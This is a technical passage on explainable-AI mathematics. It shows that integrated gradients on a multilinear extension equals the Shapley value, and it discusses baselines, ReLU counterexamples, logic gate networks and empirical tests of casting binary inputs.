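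The boundary term is missing because $t^a(1-t)^{b+1}$ is 0 at both ends. Each repetition lowers the power of $t$ by one. After $a$ steps, the remaining integral is that of $(1-t)^{a+b}$, which is $1/(a+b+1)$, and the fractions in front multiply to $a!\,b!/(a+b)!$. The result is $a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$. Setting $a = |S|$ and $b = n-1-|S|$ gives

$$\int_0^1 t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}\,dt = \frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!},$$

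which is the Shapley weight of $S$. The two formulas therefore agree in every term.

In the running example, $g = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3$. For $x_1$, the sets $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$ each have weight $t(1-t)$ and marginal effect 1, while $\{x_2,x_3\}$ has weight $t^2$ and marginal effect 2. The derivative is $2t(1-t) + 2t^2 = 2t$, which integrates to 1. The three weights integrate to 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, as in the Shapley calculation. For $x_2$ and $x_3$ the derivative is $t$, which integrates to 1/2.

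The integral also gives every size of $S$ the same total weight. There are $\binom{n-1}{s}$ sets with $s$ members, and their Shapley weights add up to $1/n$ for every $s$. The gradient at a single point on the diagonal puts most of its weight on a much narrower range of sizes. With 100 other inputs and $t = 0.5$, nearly all the weight falls on sets with 35 to 65 members, so the gradient there contains almost no information about what input $i$ does when few other inputs are on.

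*An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) traces Owen's own proof to the same identity, known as the Beta integral, and studies a game for which the integral is much easier than the sum. Each player $i$ succeeds independently with probability $p_i$, and the value of a coalition is the probability that at least one member succeeds. The extension is $1 - \prod_j (1 - p_jx_j)$, so the Shapley value is

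$$\phi_i = p_i\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i}(1-p_jt)\,dt.$$

With two players and probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, this gives Shapley values of 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to the 0.9 probability that at least one succeeds. With $n$ players, the original formula sums over $2^{n-1}$ sets for each player, while the integral still has only one variable.

### Random arrival times

The second proof doesn't need a formula for the weights. Each input switches from 0 to 1 at a random time, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently of the others. All $n!$ orders of switching are equally likely, so the expected change in output when input $i$ switches is its Shapley value.

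Now suppose input $i$ arrives at time $t$. Each other input has already arrived with probability $t$, so the expected change from switching on input $i$ is the partial derivative of $g$ with respect to that input at $(t,\dots,t)$. Since all arrival times are equally likely, we average this derivative by integrating over $t$ from 0 to 1. Both calculations give the same expected change, so the integral is the Shapley value.

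In the running example, input 2 adds 1 to the output if input 1 is already present and 0 otherwise. Input 1 comes before input 2 in half of the orderings, so the Shapley value of input 2 is 1/2. The same is true of input 3. Input 1 adds 1 for each of inputs 2 and 3 that is already present. Each is present with probability 1/2, so the Shapley value of input 1 is 1.

This argument also explains how a path through the middle of the cube can give the same answer as paths along its edges. Each sequence of arrivals moves from vertex to vertex along the edges. At time $t$, the average position over all sequences is $(t,\dots,t)$, and the average output is $g(t,\dots,t)$ because each input is on independently of the others. For a general function, the average output differs from the output at the average position.

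*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) starts from this probabilistic form, in which a feature's average marginal effect is a function of the probability that each other feature is present. *DU-Shapley* (2023) also describes the Shapley value this way, as the expected marginal effect of joining a random set whose inclusion probability is drawn uniformly from [0, 1].

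### Sharing out the monomials

The third proof uses the monomial form of the extension. Both methods are linear, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of the functions' attributions. It is therefore enough to compare the two methods on a single product.

Take the product of $m$ inputs. Its derivative with respect to one of them is the product of the other $m-1$, which is $t^{m-1}$ on the diagonal and integrates to $1/m$. For the Shapley value, the product stays at 0 until the last of its members switches on, and that member gets the whole change of 1. Each member is last in $1/m$ of the orders, so its Shapley value is also $1/m$. Inputs outside the product get 0 from both methods. Adding up the monomials gives

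$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{a(S)}{|S|},$$

so each interaction coefficient is divided equally among the inputs in its product. In the running example, $x_1x_2$ gives 1/2 to each of its members and so does $x_1x_3$, for totals of $(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

The equal split depends on every exponent being 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, compare the two methods on products of powers, with each input measured from its baseline. Integrated gradients divides such a product among its inputs in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the total to $x_1$, and the Shapley value gives it half. They find the equal split naive, given the structure of the function. But with binary inputs, $x_1^{100}$ and $x_1$ are equal,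 so the exponent contains no information about the model.

The polynomial $x_1^2x_2 + x_1x_3$ has the same truth table as the running example, but integrated gradients gives $x_1$ two thirds of the first product, so the attributions are $(\tfrac76,\tfrac13,\tfrac12)$ instead of $(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

### From Owen's theorem to integrated gradients

*DU-Shapley* identifies the diagonal integral as Theorem 5 of Owen's 1972 paper. Owen's technique has also been used for other values. For example, *The multilinear extension and the coalition structure value* (1993), which he co-wrote, adapts it to games whose players are divided into groups.

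The formula for integrated gradients has a separate origin in Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book on games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. Economists used the Aumann–Shapley value to divide the cost of a project among participants with different demands. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients corresponds to this cost-sharing method, and they take a theorem about path methods from the cost-sharing literature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) writes out the cost-sharing formula and notes that it is the same integral.

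The 2017 paper adopted the integral and applied it to the network itself. It treats the Shapley value as a separate method that can give different answers. Owen proved that applying the same integral to his polynomial gives the Shapley value, so in that case the two methods agree.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe another connection, which holds for any sufficiently smooth function. They divide each feature's change into $m$ equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and add up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. As $m$ grows, random paths through this finer grid concentrate around the diagonal, and the totals approach integrated gradients. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ with baseline (0,0) and explained input (5,1), the ordinary Shapley value gives 170 to $x_1$ and 46 to $x_2$, while the totals from finer divisions approach 180 and 36.

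For a multilinear function, dividing an input's change into $m$ steps does not affect the input's attribution. Each input is the average of its steps, so a function that is linear in the input is also linear in each step. The Shapley values of the steps therefore equal their integrated gradients, which add up to the integrated gradients of the original input.

### Any two endpoints

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved that integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree on a multilinear function for any baseline $r$ and explained input $s$ with real coordinates. The result still holds if the function also includes a sum of functions that each depend on a single input.

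We can reduce this to the earlier case by writing $x_i = r_i + z_i(s_i - r_i)$, so that every $z_i$ goes from 0 to 1. A function that is linear in $x_i$ is also linear in $z_i$, so the proofs above apply in $z$. This also covers binary inputs that go from 1 to 0, where $x_i = 1 - z_i$. The two methods also agree on the additive part, because a function $h_i$ of one input contributes $h_i(s_i) - h_i(r_i)$ to that input under both, even if $h_i$ is nonlinear.

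For the product $x_1x_2$, the attribution of the first input is

$$(s_1-r_1)\,\frac{r_2+s_2}{2},$$

which is its own change multiplied by the average of the other input's two values. One of Sun and Sundararajan's examples is a firm that imports a good, with spending equal to the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. If the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the final partial derivative gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. Their formula for a product of three inputs gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

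### The uniqueness theorem

Sun and Sundararajan also proved that no other attribution method satisfies the following five axioms on functions that are multilinear plus additive. Their definition of an attribution already includes completeness.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Additivity | The attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of their attributions. |
| Dummy | An input gets 0 if the function doesn't depend on it between the two endpoints. |
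| Conditional Nonnegativity | If the function never falls as an input rises, the input's attribution is at least 0 when the input goes up and at most 0 when it goes down. |
| Anonymity | Relabelling the inputs only relabels the attributions. |
| Affine Scale Invariance | Changing an input's units or zero point leaves the attributions unchanged. |

The proof first shows that, on multilinear functions, any method satisfying the first three axioms gives each input a weighted average of its marginal effects over the orders in which the inputs can be switched. The weights may still depend on the endpoints. Affine Scale Invariance makes them the same for all endpoints, because rescaling can turn any pair of endpoints that differ in every input into $(0,\dots,0)$ and $(1,\dots,1)$. Anonymity then makes all orders count equally, which gives the Shapley value.

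Conditional Nonnegativity rules out negative weights. For any edge of the cube, there is a multilinear function that rises along that edge and is flat along every other edge in the same direction. This function never falls as the input for that direction rises, so the axiom requires that input's attribution to be nonnegative, but a negative weight on the edge would make it negative.

Shapley's original theorem is about methods that use only the values of coalitions. The methods here may use gradients or anything else inside the cube, including curved paths, but any method that satisfies the axioms still gives the Shapley value on a multilinear function. The axioms need to hold only for multilinear and additive functions. Theorems in cost sharing usually require their axioms to hold for every cost function, so several methods may satisfy them on a particular function. Sun and Sundararajan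 give the example of convex functions, on which integrated gradients satisfies all the axioms of a theorem meant to single out the Shapley method.

The 2017 paper claimed that integrated gradients is unique for general functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work found counterexamples, and they prove replacement theorems with different axioms. The result for multilinear functions has a separate proof, which works directly with the attributions of monomials. But that result applies only after we replace the network with its extension, which the axioms don't require.

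### How the baseline changes the attributions

The truth table determines $g$, so it also determines the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give two networks the same attributions if their outputs are equal for all inputs, and they call this requirement Implementation Invariance. It doesn't apply to networks A and B, because their outputs differ at fractional inputs. Integrated gradients on the extension still gives both networks $(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, because their outputs are equal at the vertices.

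An input with the same value in the baseline and the explained input gets an attribution of 0. If $k$ inputs differ, the path from baseline to explained input stays on a $k$-dimensional face of the cube, and the attributions depend only on the network's values at the $2^k$ vertices of that face. The inputs that agree determine which face it is, so their values can still affect the other attributions.

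The table below shows the running example with (1,1,1) as the explained input and each of the other vertices as the baseline.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | 3/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (0,1,1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

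In the first five rows the output at the baseline is 0, so there is a difference of 2 to divide, but the attribution of $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 2. If the baseline already has $x_2$ and $x_3$ switched on, $x_1$ gets the full 2. If it already has $x_1$ switched on, the other two inputs get 1 each.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and represents a complete absence of signal, such as a black image. Five candidates here meet the first condition. The second is hard to apply to binary data, because a 0 in the lifts column is a fact about the house rather than missing information. If the inputs are a mask, the choice of replacement values already determines what 0 means.

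Swapping the baseline and the explained input only reverses the signs of the attributions. Going from (1,1,1) to (0,0,0) gives $(-1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, because the path is the same line in the opposite direction. The interaction coefficients relative to (1,1,1) give the same attributions. For example, input 1 gets its own coefficient plus half of each of its two pair coefficients, a total of $-2 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = -1$.

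### Fractional baselines

The baseline can also be a point inside the cube, such as $p = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Each coordinate $p_j$ is then the probability that input $j$ is on.

For an explained input $x$, let $v_p(S)$ be the value of $g$ when the inputs in $S$ have their explained values and every other input $j$ has the value $p_j$. Since $g$ averages over independent draws, $v_p(S)$ is the model's average output when we fix the inputs in $S$ and draw the others independently with probabilities $p_j$. By the theorem for any two endpoints, integrated gradients from $p$ to $x$ gives the Shapley value of $v_p$. The attributions add up to $f(x) - g(p)$.

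We get the same result by drawing binary baselines with these probabilities and averaging their attributions, because the Shapley value of an average is the average of the Shapley values. For $p = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, all eight vertices are equally likely baselines. Averaging the seven rows of the table and a row of zeros for $(1,1,1)$ gives $(\tfrac34,\tfrac38,\tfrac38)$. These add up to $\tfrac32$, which is the output at $(1,1,1)$ minus the average output, or $2 - \tfrac12$.

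Sundararajan and Najmi use the name Random Baseline Shapley for the Shapley value with randomly drawn baselines. They prove that if the features are independent, it equals another common version, in which $v(S)$ is the expected output given that the features in $S$ have the same values as in the input being explained.

Inputs in real data are rarely independent, so it matters whether we draw baselines as whole records or draw each input separately. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the function $x_1x_2$ with data in which half the records are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The average output over the data is 1/2. Each input is 1 in half of the records, so drawing the two independently gives an average output of 1/4. With (1,1) as the explained input, integrated gradients on the extension from $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ gives 3/8 to each input, for a total of 3/4. Averaging over whole records as baselines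 gives 1/4 to each, for a total of 1/2. So to compare a house with the average prediction over the data, we should average the attributions over real houses as baselines instead of setting $p$ to the column averages.

A fractional baseline also requires more model outputs. Every input with $p_j$ strictly between 0 and 1 differs from its explained value, so if all the inputs have fractional baselines, the attributions depend on the model's outputs at all $2^n$ vertices.

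### Continuous inputs

If we interpolate only over the binary inputs, a continuous input such as area can make the two methods disagree. Suppose a lift adds $h(c)$ to the price of a house with area $c$, and we compare a house that has a lift with a smaller one that doesn't. Integrated gradients gives the lift the average of $h(c)$ over all areas between those of the two houses, while the Shapley value averages $h(c)$ over only those two areas. These averages are equal if $h$ is linear, but generally not if it is curved. For example, if a lift adds value only in houses above some threshold area, its integrated gradients attribution depends on where the threshold falls between the two houses' areas.

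The networks A and B illustrate both cases when the third input is a number $c$ between 0 and 2. The extension of B, $x_1c + x_1x_2$, is linear in $c$, while the additional term in the extension of A, $(1-x_1)\,x_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-1)$, has a kink at $c = 1$. The attributions below use (0,0,0) as the baseline and (1,1,2) as the explained input.

| Network and method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
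| B, both methods | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A, integrated gradients | 1.29 | 0.54 | 1.17 |
| A, Shapley value | 1.17 | 0.67 | 1.17 |

Every row adds up to 3. The extra term in A is 0 at both endpoints, so it doesn't change the total, but it changes how the methods divide it. For $c$, the two methods happen to agree.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, show that the methods also agree between $(0,\dots,0)$ and $(1,\dots,1)$ if the function is a product in which every input goes through the same differentiable function, such as $\cos(x_1)\cos(x_2)$. (This is the statistician Art Owen, not Guillermo Owen, who introduced the extension.) Swapping the inputs leaves such a product unchanged, so both methods must divide it equally between the inputs. Sums of these products work too, but Hama and colleagues regard them as quite special, and a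 lift and an area would rarely enter a model symmetrically. The methods agree between every pair of endpoints only if the function is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one.

Using a mask for the area restores exact equality, because the extension is then multilinear in all the inputs. The last row of the table gives the resulting attributions for network A. But these attributions no longer use the network's predictions for areas in between, even though houses with those areas could exist.

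## Integrated gradients on the original network compared with the extension

Integrated gradients depends on the outputs at fractional inputs when it is applied to the original network rather than the extension, so two networks that agree on every binary input can get different attributions.

For example, integrated gradients can be computed for networks A and B with (0,0,0) as the baseline and (1,1,1) as the explained input. At the point $(t,t,t)$ the sum inside A is $4t-2$, so A outputs 0 over the first half of the path. Over the second half its gradient is (2, 1, 1), which gives attributions of $(1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The sum inside B is $5t-3$, which is positive only after $t = \tfrac35$. B's gradient is (3, 1, 1) over the remaining two fifths of the path, so its attributions are (1.2, 0.4, 0.4).

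The gradient of a single ReLU unit is always either zero or the unit's list of weights. Integrated gradients therefore divides the total in proportion to the weights, which is 2:1:1 for A and 3:1:1 for B. But the truth table doesn't determine the weights. For any $a \ge 2$, the network

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(ax_1 + x_2 + x_3 - a)$$

has the same truth table as A and B. Its output starts to rise at $t = a/(a+2)$, and its attributions are

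$$\left(\frac{2a}{a+2},\ \frac{2}{a+2},\ \frac{2}{a+2}\right).$$

| $a$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (network A) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 (network B) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 98 | 1.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

As $a$ grows, the attributions tend to (2, 0, 0), but for every $a$ in the family, switching off $x_2$ at (1,1,1) lowers the output from 2 to 1. Someone who read the last row as a description of the model's behaviour on binary inputs would wrongly conclude that $x_2$ and $x_3$ hardly matter.

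### All the credit to an input that never matters

The disagreement can be worse than this. Consider the function

$$F(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - |2x_1 - 1|).$$

A small ReLU network can compute it, because $|s| = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$. When $x_1$ is 0 or 1, the absolute value is 1 and the second term is 0. So $F$ equals $x_1$ at all four vertices, its extension is $x_1$, and integrated gradients on the extension gives (1, 0).

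On the path from (0,0) to (1,1), the second term of the original function is positive from $t = \tfrac13$ until the end:

| Part of the path | Derivative in $x_1$ | Derivative in $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $0$ to $\tfrac13$ | 1 | 0 |
| $\tfrac13$ to $\tfrac12$ | 4 | 1.5 |
| $\tfrac12$ to $1$ | −2 | 1.5 |

The three parts contribute $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 - 1 = 0$ for $x_1$ and $0 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac34 = 1$ for $x_2$. Integrated gradients on the original function therefore gives $(0, 1)$, which assigns all the credit to $x_2$, even though $x_2$ never changes the output on binary data.

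This doesn't violate the Dummy axiom, because $F$ does depend on $x_2$ inside the square.

We can use the same bump to produce any attributions with the same sum. Adding $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j - |2x_i-1|)$ to a network doesn't change its values at the vertices, but moves $2c/3$ of the credit from input $i$ to input $j$. Since $c$ can be positive or negative, and we can add a bump for every pair of inputs, the truth table of a network with two or more inputs determines only the sum of the attributions along this path.

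### Why training doesn't settle the values in between

If all the training inputs are binary, the loss depends only on the network's outputs at the vertices. Two networks with the same truth table therefore have the same loss on every such training set.

In the family above, let $w$ be the weight on $x_1$ and $b$ the constant inside the ReLU, so that A has $w = 2$ and $b = -2$, while B has $w = 3$ and $b = -3$. On an example with $x_1 = 1$, changing $w$ has the same effect on the output as changing $b$, so gradient descent updates both equally. On an example with $x_1 = 0$, the unit is off and neither changes. The difference $w - b$ therefore keeps its initial value throughout training, as long as the unit remains off whenever $x_1 = 0$. This difference is 4 for A and 6 for B, so the random starting weights determine which of the two we get.

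Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would break the tie in favour of smaller $a$. Many trained networks may also vary fairly smoothly between the vertices. But any such regularity comes from the training procedure and the architecture, so we would have to check it for each network.

### When the two methods agree

Sun and Sundararajan also proved the converse of their agreement theorem. If integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree for every pair of endpoints, the function must be the sum of a multilinear function and an additive function.

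Their proof starts with two inputs and compares the diagonal of a rectangle with its edges. Draw $x_1$ horizontally and $x_2$ vertically, and let $T_1$ be the triangle above the diagonal and $T_2$ the triangle below it. Stokes' theorem relates the change in the function along each triangle's edges to the integral of the mixed second derivative over its interior. Combining the two triangles gives

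$$\mathrm{IG}_2 - \phi_2 = \frac12\left(\int_{T_1}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} - \int_{T_2}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\right).$$

The mixed derivative measures how strongly the inputs interact at each point. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree when its integral is the same on both sides of the diagonal. For $x_1^2x_2$ on the unit square, the mixed derivative is $2x_1$, which integrates to $\tfrac13$ above the diagonal and $\tfrac23$ below. Integrated gradients therefore gives $x_2$ an attribution of $\tfrac13$, while the Shapley value is $\tfrac12$.

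Now suppose the two triangles have equal totals in every rectangle. If we cut a rectangle into four equal quarters, the two triangles in the lower-left quarter have equal totals, as do the two in the upper-right. Subtracting these shows that the upper-left and lower-right quarters also have equal totals. Applying this to a chain of rectangles extends the equality across the plane, so the mixed derivative must be constant. The function is then a multiple of $x_1x_2$ plus a function of $x_1$ alone and a function of $x_2$ alone. With more inputs, the same argument applies to each pair while the others stay fixed.

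Agreement for a single pair of endpoints implies much less. Network A matches the Shapley value between (0,0,0) and (1,1,1), although it is not multilinear plus additive. Moving the baseline to (0,1,0) breaks the match for A and creates one for B:

| Baseline | Shapley value | Integrated gradients on A | Integrated gradients on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (1.2, 0.4, 0.4) |
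| (0,1,0) | (1.5, 0, 0.5) | (1.33, 0, 0.67) | (1.5, 0, 0.5) |

So checking a network against exact Shapley values for one baseline tells us little about the next baseline.

The converse also needs fractional endpoints, which binary data never supply. The function $x_1x_2 + x_1(1-x_1)x_2(1-x_2)$ is not multilinear plus additive, but between any two vertices its integrated gradients equal those of $x_1x_2$. The extra term is zero at every vertex, and its contributions to each input cancel along the path. The theorem therefore doesn't say that integrated gradients on the original network must fail somewhere on binary data. (The proof also assumes continuous second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack at their kinks.)

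### Stacking multilinear pieces

Making every unit of a network multilinear doesn't guarantee that the whole network computes the multilinear extension, because a multilinear function of multilinear functions need not be multilinear. For example, the product $uv$ is linear in $u$ and in $v$, but if both equal the same input $x$, the result is $x^2$. The multilinear extension is $x$, which agrees with $x^2$ at 0 and 1 but nowhere in between.

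The product treats $u$ and $v$ as independent random variables, but they always have the same value. If $x$ is 1 with probability 0.5, then $u$ and $v$ are both 1 with probability 0.5, but the product gives 0.25.

Differentiable logic gate networks have this structure. Kim (2026), in *Fitting Multilinear Polynomials for Logic Gate Networks*, studies networks in which every neuron is a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that reads two neurons from the layer below. Each of the 16 possible two-input gates is a multilinear polynomial with four coefficients. For example, AND is $uv$, OR is $u + v - uv$, and XOR (true when exactly one input is true) is $u + v - 2uv$. Kim trains the four coefficients directly and then rounds each neuron to the nearest gate. With six layers, the better of Kim's two training methods reaches 98.30% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 58.97% on the small photographs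 of CIFAR-10.

The wiring between layers is random, and a neuron in the sixth layer depends on the inputs through up to $2^6 = 64$ paths. If two of these paths lead to the same input, the stacked polynomial can contain a power of that input above 1.

Two small circuits with the same truth table illustrate the effect on attributions. Both output 1 exactly when $x_1$ and at least one of the other two inputs are on.

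| Circuit | Polynomial from stacking the gates | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$) | $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 - x_1x_2x_3$ | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) OR ($x_1$ AND $x_3$) | $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 - x_1^2x_2x_3$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The first circuit uses each input once, so no gate combines two signals that share an input. The stacked polynomial therefore equals the multilinear extension, so integrated gradients gives the Shapley value. The second circuit uses $x_1$ twice, and $x_1$ loses a quarter of its credit.

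We could repair the second polynomial by multiplying it out and replacing $x_1^2$ with $x_1$. In a deep network, however, multiplying out can produce exponentially many terms, which is what we hoped to avoid.

### Casting, interpolating and jumping

Hama and colleagues compare their three ways of handling binary inputs mainly by how much computation each one needs. Suppose $m$ of the inputs are binary and the rest are continuous.

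Casting requires one gradient of the original network at each step along the path, so 500 steps require 500 gradients whether the model has five binary inputs or 36. Many machine learning models already convert binary values to real numbers during fitting, so casting requires no new code.

Interpolating requires computing a new set of outputs at every step, with one output for each combination of the binary inputs that differ between the two endpoints. With 12 differing inputs and 500 steps, that is $2^{12} \times 500$, or about two million network runs.

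Jumping switches each binary input at a single point on the path, so the network never receives a fractional value for it. But we have to decide when each input jumps. With one binary input, Hama and colleagues find the midpoint of the path natural, though they know of no axiom that requires it. With $m$ binary inputs, we could make them all jump at the midpoint, but we would still have to choose one of $m!$ orders. Averaging over all the orders avoids this choice, but the amount of computation then grows exponentially with $m$.

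The choice of method can change the attributions a lot. Suppose a lift adds $c^2$ to the price of a house with area $c$, in suitable units. Going from area 0 without a lift to area 2 with one then raises the price by 4. Let $x$ be 1 if the house has a lift and 0 otherwise. A network could compute this price as $xc^2$ or as $x^2c^2$, which are equal when $x$ is 0 or 1.

| Method | Credit to the lift | Credit to the area |
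|---|---|---|
| Casting, if the network computes $xc^2$ | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| Casting, if the network computes $x^2c^2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Interpolating | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| Jumping at the midpoint | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value, with the area as a switch too | 2 | 2 |

Interpolating and jumping give the same answer for both networks, but casting does not. Hama and colleagues still recommend casting for its speed and simplicity. Their argument about speed applies to exact calculation. Sampling some of the combinations would be much faster, and they do this themselves when estimating Shapley values for houses.

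An earlier method, *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, gives a way to order simultaneous jumps. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) developed it to explain credit-scoring models that combine neural networks with decision trees. A tree's output is constant except where an input crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and ordinary integrated gradients can't explain it. Merrill and colleagues point out that approximating each step with a steep slope and taking a limit gives different attributions depending on the approximation. A and B differ because of the same ambiguity.

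Their method adds the credit from ordinary integrated gradients on the smooth stretches of the path to the credit from the jumps, where it assigns each change in output to the input that crossed a threshold. If $k$ inputs cross thresholds at the same point, the method uses the model's values for all $2^k$ combinations of "just before" and "just after" to divide the change among them with the Shapley weights.

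These weights follow from symmetry and linearity. If a function rises from 0 to 1 only when all $k$ inputs have crossed their thresholds, the inputs play identical roles, so each must get a weight of $1/k$. Merrill and colleagues then work out the weights for the other combinations one at a time, by joining neighbouring regions until one of the thresholds disappears.

For binary inputs that all jump at the midpoint, this amounts to averaging over all the orders in which they could jump. With $k$ differing binary inputs, it needs $2^k$ network outputs once instead of at every step, so the example with 12 differing inputs takes 4,096 runs for the jumps rather than two million. If all the inputs are binary, the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

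The method still depends on where the thresholds are. A tree trained on binary data behaves the same on that data whether it splits an input at 0.3 or at 0.7. If a tree with the truth table of the running example splits $x_1$ at 0.3, $x_2$ at 0.5 and $x_3$ at 0.7, the inputs cross their thresholds in that order and the attributions are (0, 1, 1). Moving the split on $x_1$ to 0.9 makes $x_1$ cross last, and the attributions become (2, 0, 0). Putting every split at 0.5 avoids the problem.

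Casting also applies when the binary inputs are switches that replace a unit's activation inside the network with a stored one. The later layers then receive a blend of the two activations. They can process it because activations are continuous, but it may be unlike anything the network produces on real inputs. A later ReLU can also respond to the blend as A does or as B does. Hama and colleagues test casting only on the inputs of tabular models, so we can't infer from their results how well it works for these switches.

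### Tests on house prices and electron collisions

The counterexamples prove that casting can go badly wrong. Whether it does on trained networks has to be tested, and Hama and colleagues provide some evidence from insertion and deletion tests.

An insertion test starts from one input and changes its features to those of another, one at a time, beginning with the feature whose attribution predicts the largest increase in output. If the ranking is good, the output rises early. The score is the sum of the outputs along the way minus what the sum would be if the output moved in a straight line from start to finish:

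$$\sum_{j=0}^{n} f(x^{(j)}) - \frac{n+1}{2}\bigl(f(x^{(0)}) + f(x^{(n)})\bigr),$$

where $x^{(j)}$ is the input after $j$ changes. A deletion test uses the opposite order and measures how far the output stays below the line. Higher scores are better in both tests.

In the running example, A and B both rank $x_1$ first. Changing $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in that order gives outputs of 0, 0, 1 and 2. These add up to 3, while the values on the straight line add up to 4, so the insertion score is −1. Attributions of (1, 0.5, 0.5) and (1.96, 0.02, 0.02) get the same score because they rank the inputs the same way, so the tests can't detect the kind of error in the table at the start of this section.

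Hama and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers on 80% of the Bangalore housing records, which have 38 features, 36 of them binary. They then explained its predictions for 391 other houses. The paper's counts don't quite match, since a fifth of the 1,591 complete records would be about 318. For each house explained, they found the 20 nearest houses that differed from it in at least 12 features and used the one whose predicted price differed most as the baseline.

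The comparison method was Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the model on many masked inputs and fitting a weighted linear regression to the outputs. Kernel SHAP used 120,000 samples, and integrated gradients with casting used 500 steps.

For the CERN collisions, the network predicts the mass of a pair of particles from 16 features, of which only the two charges are binary. The test used 2,000 collisions, each paired with a nearby one that differed in all 16 features. Kernel SHAP could calculate the Shapley values exactly because there are only $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ combinations of features.

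| Test | Kernel SHAP | Integrated gradients with casting | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangalore, insertion | 0.628 | 0.572 | −0.020 |
| Bangalore, deletion | 0.423 | 0.422 | −0.023 |
| CERN, insertion | 18.535 | 18.289 | −0.380 |
| CERN, deletion | 16.752 | 16.315 | −0.268 |

On the houses, casting scores 9% lower than Kernel SHAP for insertion. The average difference is 0.057 with a standard error of 0.007, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two methods are tied for deletion. DeepLIFT, a faster method that propagates differences from the baseline through the network, scores 0.425 for deletion, so this test barely separates the better methods. On the collisions, casting is 1% to 3% behind.

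On the collisions, the gap between Kernel SHAP and casting widens when the endpoints are less alike. With random pairs, Kernel SHAP scores 30.392 for insertion and 11.806 for deletion, while casting scores 28.430 and 10.643. With the average of all collisions as the baseline, casting is 8% behind Kernel SHAP for insertion and 10% behind for deletion. That baseline has charges near zero, which no real particle in the data has, so both methods run the network on impossible inputs.

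Hama and colleagues also retrained both models after removing the features that each method ranked highest. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly at first, but the loss rose almost linearly for both methods, so this test didn't clearly show which method was better.

These results are encouraging for casting, but they are only indirect evidence about the extension because Hama and colleagues never ran interpolation. Kernel SHAP is a reasonable stand-in for it on the housing data, where at most two of the differing features are continuous, though sampling adds some error. It is a weaker stand-in on the collision data because it treats the 14 continuous features as switches between two values, whereas interpolating over the two charges alone would let the other features vary along the path.

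The collision data are also an easy test of casting, because the mass of the pair follows almost entirely from the particles' energies and momenta, and charge doesn't enter the formula. If a network has learned this, its output will hardly change with the charges, whether they are −1, 1 or something in between. The housing data are more informative, and the insertion scores do differ there.

The scores depend only on the ranking, and even exact Shapley values don't always give the best-scoring one. A direct comparison of the attribution values would answer the question better, but the paper doesn't report one. In the genotype model of Niwarthana and colleagues, the gradients between the learned vectors were large and variable, so two well-behaved networks don't justify assuming that casting is safe in general.

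The network's outputs at the vertices can also be unreliable. For one random pair of collisions, the insertion score exceeded 150, although every mass in the data lies between 2 and 110. The network had produced an extreme output for an artificial mixture of the two collisions, and the extension would include that output in its average.

### Cohort Shapley

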